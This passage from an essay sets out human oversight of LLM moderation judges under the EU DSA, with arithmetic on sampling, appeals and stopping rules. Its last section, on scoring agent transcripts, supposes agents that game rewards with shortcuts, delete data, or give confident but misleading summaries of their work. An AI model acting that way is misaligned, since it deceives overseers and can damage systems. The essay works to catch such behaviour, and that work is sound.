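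Users may still object to automated moderation. In studies that Bernard describes, people trusted it less than human moderation, but LLMs could build trust by explaining decisions and guiding users through the rules. This supports Huang's view of where LLMs are most useful.

### Deciding cases or supervising the system

The EFF wants people to decide appeals, but Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024) that Article 20 lets staff supervise the complaints system without examining every complaint. They rely partly on recital 58, an explanatory passage in the DSA, which says complaint-handling *systems* must be "subject to human review where automated means are used". The wording of Article 20 supports them less, because it refers to "the decisions", which could easily mean each one.

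Their practical argument is that overworked moderators would mostly approve the software's decisions. They prefer a smaller, better-paid team of experts who study representative samples, find out why the software went wrong, and correct it. For example, if software keeps removing news reports about terrorism as propaganda, that team could correct the cause instead of restoring the reports one at a time.

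| Proposal | Routine posts | Hard cases | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Mostly classifiers | People, with help from an LLM | People, then experts |
| EFF | Software, if its accuracy is well established | People | People |
| Griffin and Stallman | Software, with experts checking samples | Software, with experts directing attention to current risks | Software under supervision, but people for most account removals |

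Even Griffin and Stallman think that someone who loses access to a platform should generally be able to talk to a person, so the dispute is mainly about smaller penalties, such as having a comment removed.

Judging by EU figures, a realistic workforce could read every appeal, although Griffin and Stallman doubt it. Users filed 165 million appeals in the law's first two years, or about 226,000 a day across all platforms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 3,800 full-time reviewers, about as many moderators as TikTok alone reports for the EU. At the 10 to 30 seconds that Huang gives as typical for ordinary moderators, it would take fewer than 400, but the reviews would probably be the cursory kind that Griffin and Stallman criticise. If appealing were easier, there would be more appeals and platforms would need more reviewers.

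A platform needs to both read appeals and check random samples, because the two methods reveal different errors. A person who reads an appeal can learn information the software didn't have, such as that a post was a joke between friends. A random sample covers missed violations and users who never appeal, but it helps only the few users whose posts are sampled unless the platform corrects the cause of the errors.

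### A plan for 2,000 reviews a day

Suppose that a service receives a million posts a day, of which 3,000 break a rule. Its LLM judge removes 2,000 posts without human review, and 1,800 of those removals are correct. It sends 800 uncertain posts to people, who find 320 violations. The judge lets the rest through, including 880 violations. The service can afford 2,000 human reviews a day and might divide them like this:

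| Group | Reviews a day | What the reviews detect | What reviewers see of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases | 800 | Low-confidence errors and gaps in the rules | Nothing until they decide |
| Severe penalties | 200 | Hacked accounts and bans based on misjudged posts | The proposed ban, but not the judge's reasoning |
| Appeals | 400 | Errors that the user's explanation brings to light | The decision, because the user is challenging it |
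| Random removals | 300 | The share of removals that are wrong | Nothing until they decide |
| Posts let through | 300 | Missed violations | Nothing until they decide |

For uncertain cases, reviewers see the post, the surrounding conversation and the policy. They could also see arguments for and against a violation, which helped people resist wrong advice in the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues. If the policy does not settle a case, the reviewer passes it to the people who write the rules. The error rate among these 800 posts is a poor measure of the judge's overall accuracy, because the service chose difficult ones.

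The 200 reviews of severe penalties cover 100 proposed account bans, with two reviewers for each. A ban goes ahead only if both agree. If each reviewer would approve 20% of mistaken bans, both would approve 4%, or somewhat more if they tend to make the same mistakes. The reviewers also need the account's login history to recognise hacked accounts. If there is immediate danger, the service can suspend the account first and review the case the same day.

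A reviewer who decides an appeal should not have worked on the original case, and should read the user's explanation before the judge's reasoning. The service cannot control how many people appeal. If more than 400 do, it should take reviewers from the uncertain cases and not from the random samples. The service needs those samples to know its overall error rate, even though nobody is waiting for the results.

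Reviewers can easily guess the judge's verdict if a queue contains only removed posts, so the service should mix in posts the judge let through. Mixing also makes the work less monotonous. If the queue held only a random sample of the posts the judge let through, about one in 1,100 would be a violation, and people often miss things that rare. In the mixed queue, almost half the posts would be violations.

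The 300 random removals would give the judge's precision to within about three percentage points each day, or just over one point when pooled over a week. A language with 5% of removals would supply only about 105 posts a week, giving a margin of error of nearly six points. The service should therefore sample smaller languages more heavily and adjust the overall figure to compensate.

Missed violations are harder to measure. Each day, the service could take 150 of the passed posts at random from the highest-scoring 1% and the other 150 from the rest. If the top 1% contains half of the missed violations, reviewers would find six or seven a day in the first sample, but only about two in four weeks in the second. From those two, the service could conclude only that the judge misses between about 60 and 1,700 low-scoring violations a day. Reviewing low-scoring posts is still worthwhile, because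 a sudden run of violations would reveal a kind that the judge does not recognise at all.

Sampling also limits how much disturbing material people see. If a tenth of the removals, or 200 posts a day, were graphic, reviewers would see about 30 of them in the random sample. The service could leave out exact copies of files that people have already checked.

### Results that should stop the automation

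The service should decide in advance which results will make it stop automatic removals, because it will be under pressure to explain bad results away. With a precision of 90%, about 30 of the 300 sampled removals would be wrong on a typical day. The service could stop automatic removals if reviewers find 45 or more wrong removals in a day's sample. Chance alone would trigger this rule about once a year. If the share of wrong removals doubled to 20%, the increase would trigger the rule on the first day about 99% of the time. A daily check like this could catch a short-lived fault like the one Meta reported.

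Stopping the judge entirely would leave people with 2,000 more posts to decide each day, twice their normal workload. If the errors are concentrated in one rule or language, the service should stop the judge only there. Otherwise, it could return to the previous version of the judge, or have the judge remove only the posts for which its confidence is highest.

A rise in missed violations needs a different response, since stopping removals would leave even more violations online. If the daily sample of high-scoring posts that the system passed contains 15 or more violations, instead of the usual six or seven, the service could restore the previous version or send more borderline posts to human reviewers. The rule can be stricter for account bans. If the system bans anyone without the two approvals, the service should stop it from banning accounts until engineers find the cause.

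### Adapting the plan to transcripts

Transcript scoring has no appeals, and each review takes much longer. Suppose that a team has 2,000 runs, 400 from each of five agents, and 100 hours of expert time. At half an hour per transcript, people can read 200:

- **150 random runs**, 75 from each of the two leading agents, to correct the judge's scores for both.
- **20 runs that the judge flagged as dangerous**, such as those in which an agent may have deleted data.
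- **20 runs on which the judge and a second method disagree**, such as a program that checks the result.
- **10 surprising successes**, on tasks that the other agents failed, to look for shortcuts.

Most of the review time goes to the random runs because the main purpose is to compare agents, and the judge may be more lenient towards one of them. Spreading the 150 runs over all five agents would leave only 30 for each. Even with 75 for each of two agents, combining human and judge labels would give each agent's success rate only to within about eight percentage points, assuming both succeed about 30% of the time and the judge is as accurate as in the earlier arithmetic. The margin on the difference between them would be about 11 points, so a five-point lead would not be enough to declare a winner.

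Reviewers should decide before they see the judge's verdict. They should read the agent's own summary last, because a confident account can persuade people too. Checking the result first often saves time, but reviewers still need to read the transcript to find out whether the agent cheated or caused damage along the way.

The stopping rule depends on how the team uses the scores. If the scores are training rewards, reviewers should regularly read about 30 randomly chosen runs that the judge rewarded, and the team should pause training if the same trick appears twice. If one in six rewarded runs uses the trick, a sample of 30 will include it at least twice 97% of the time. If the judge monitors agents with access to real systems and misses even one serious action, the company should require human approval for similar actions until it has fixed the monitoring.
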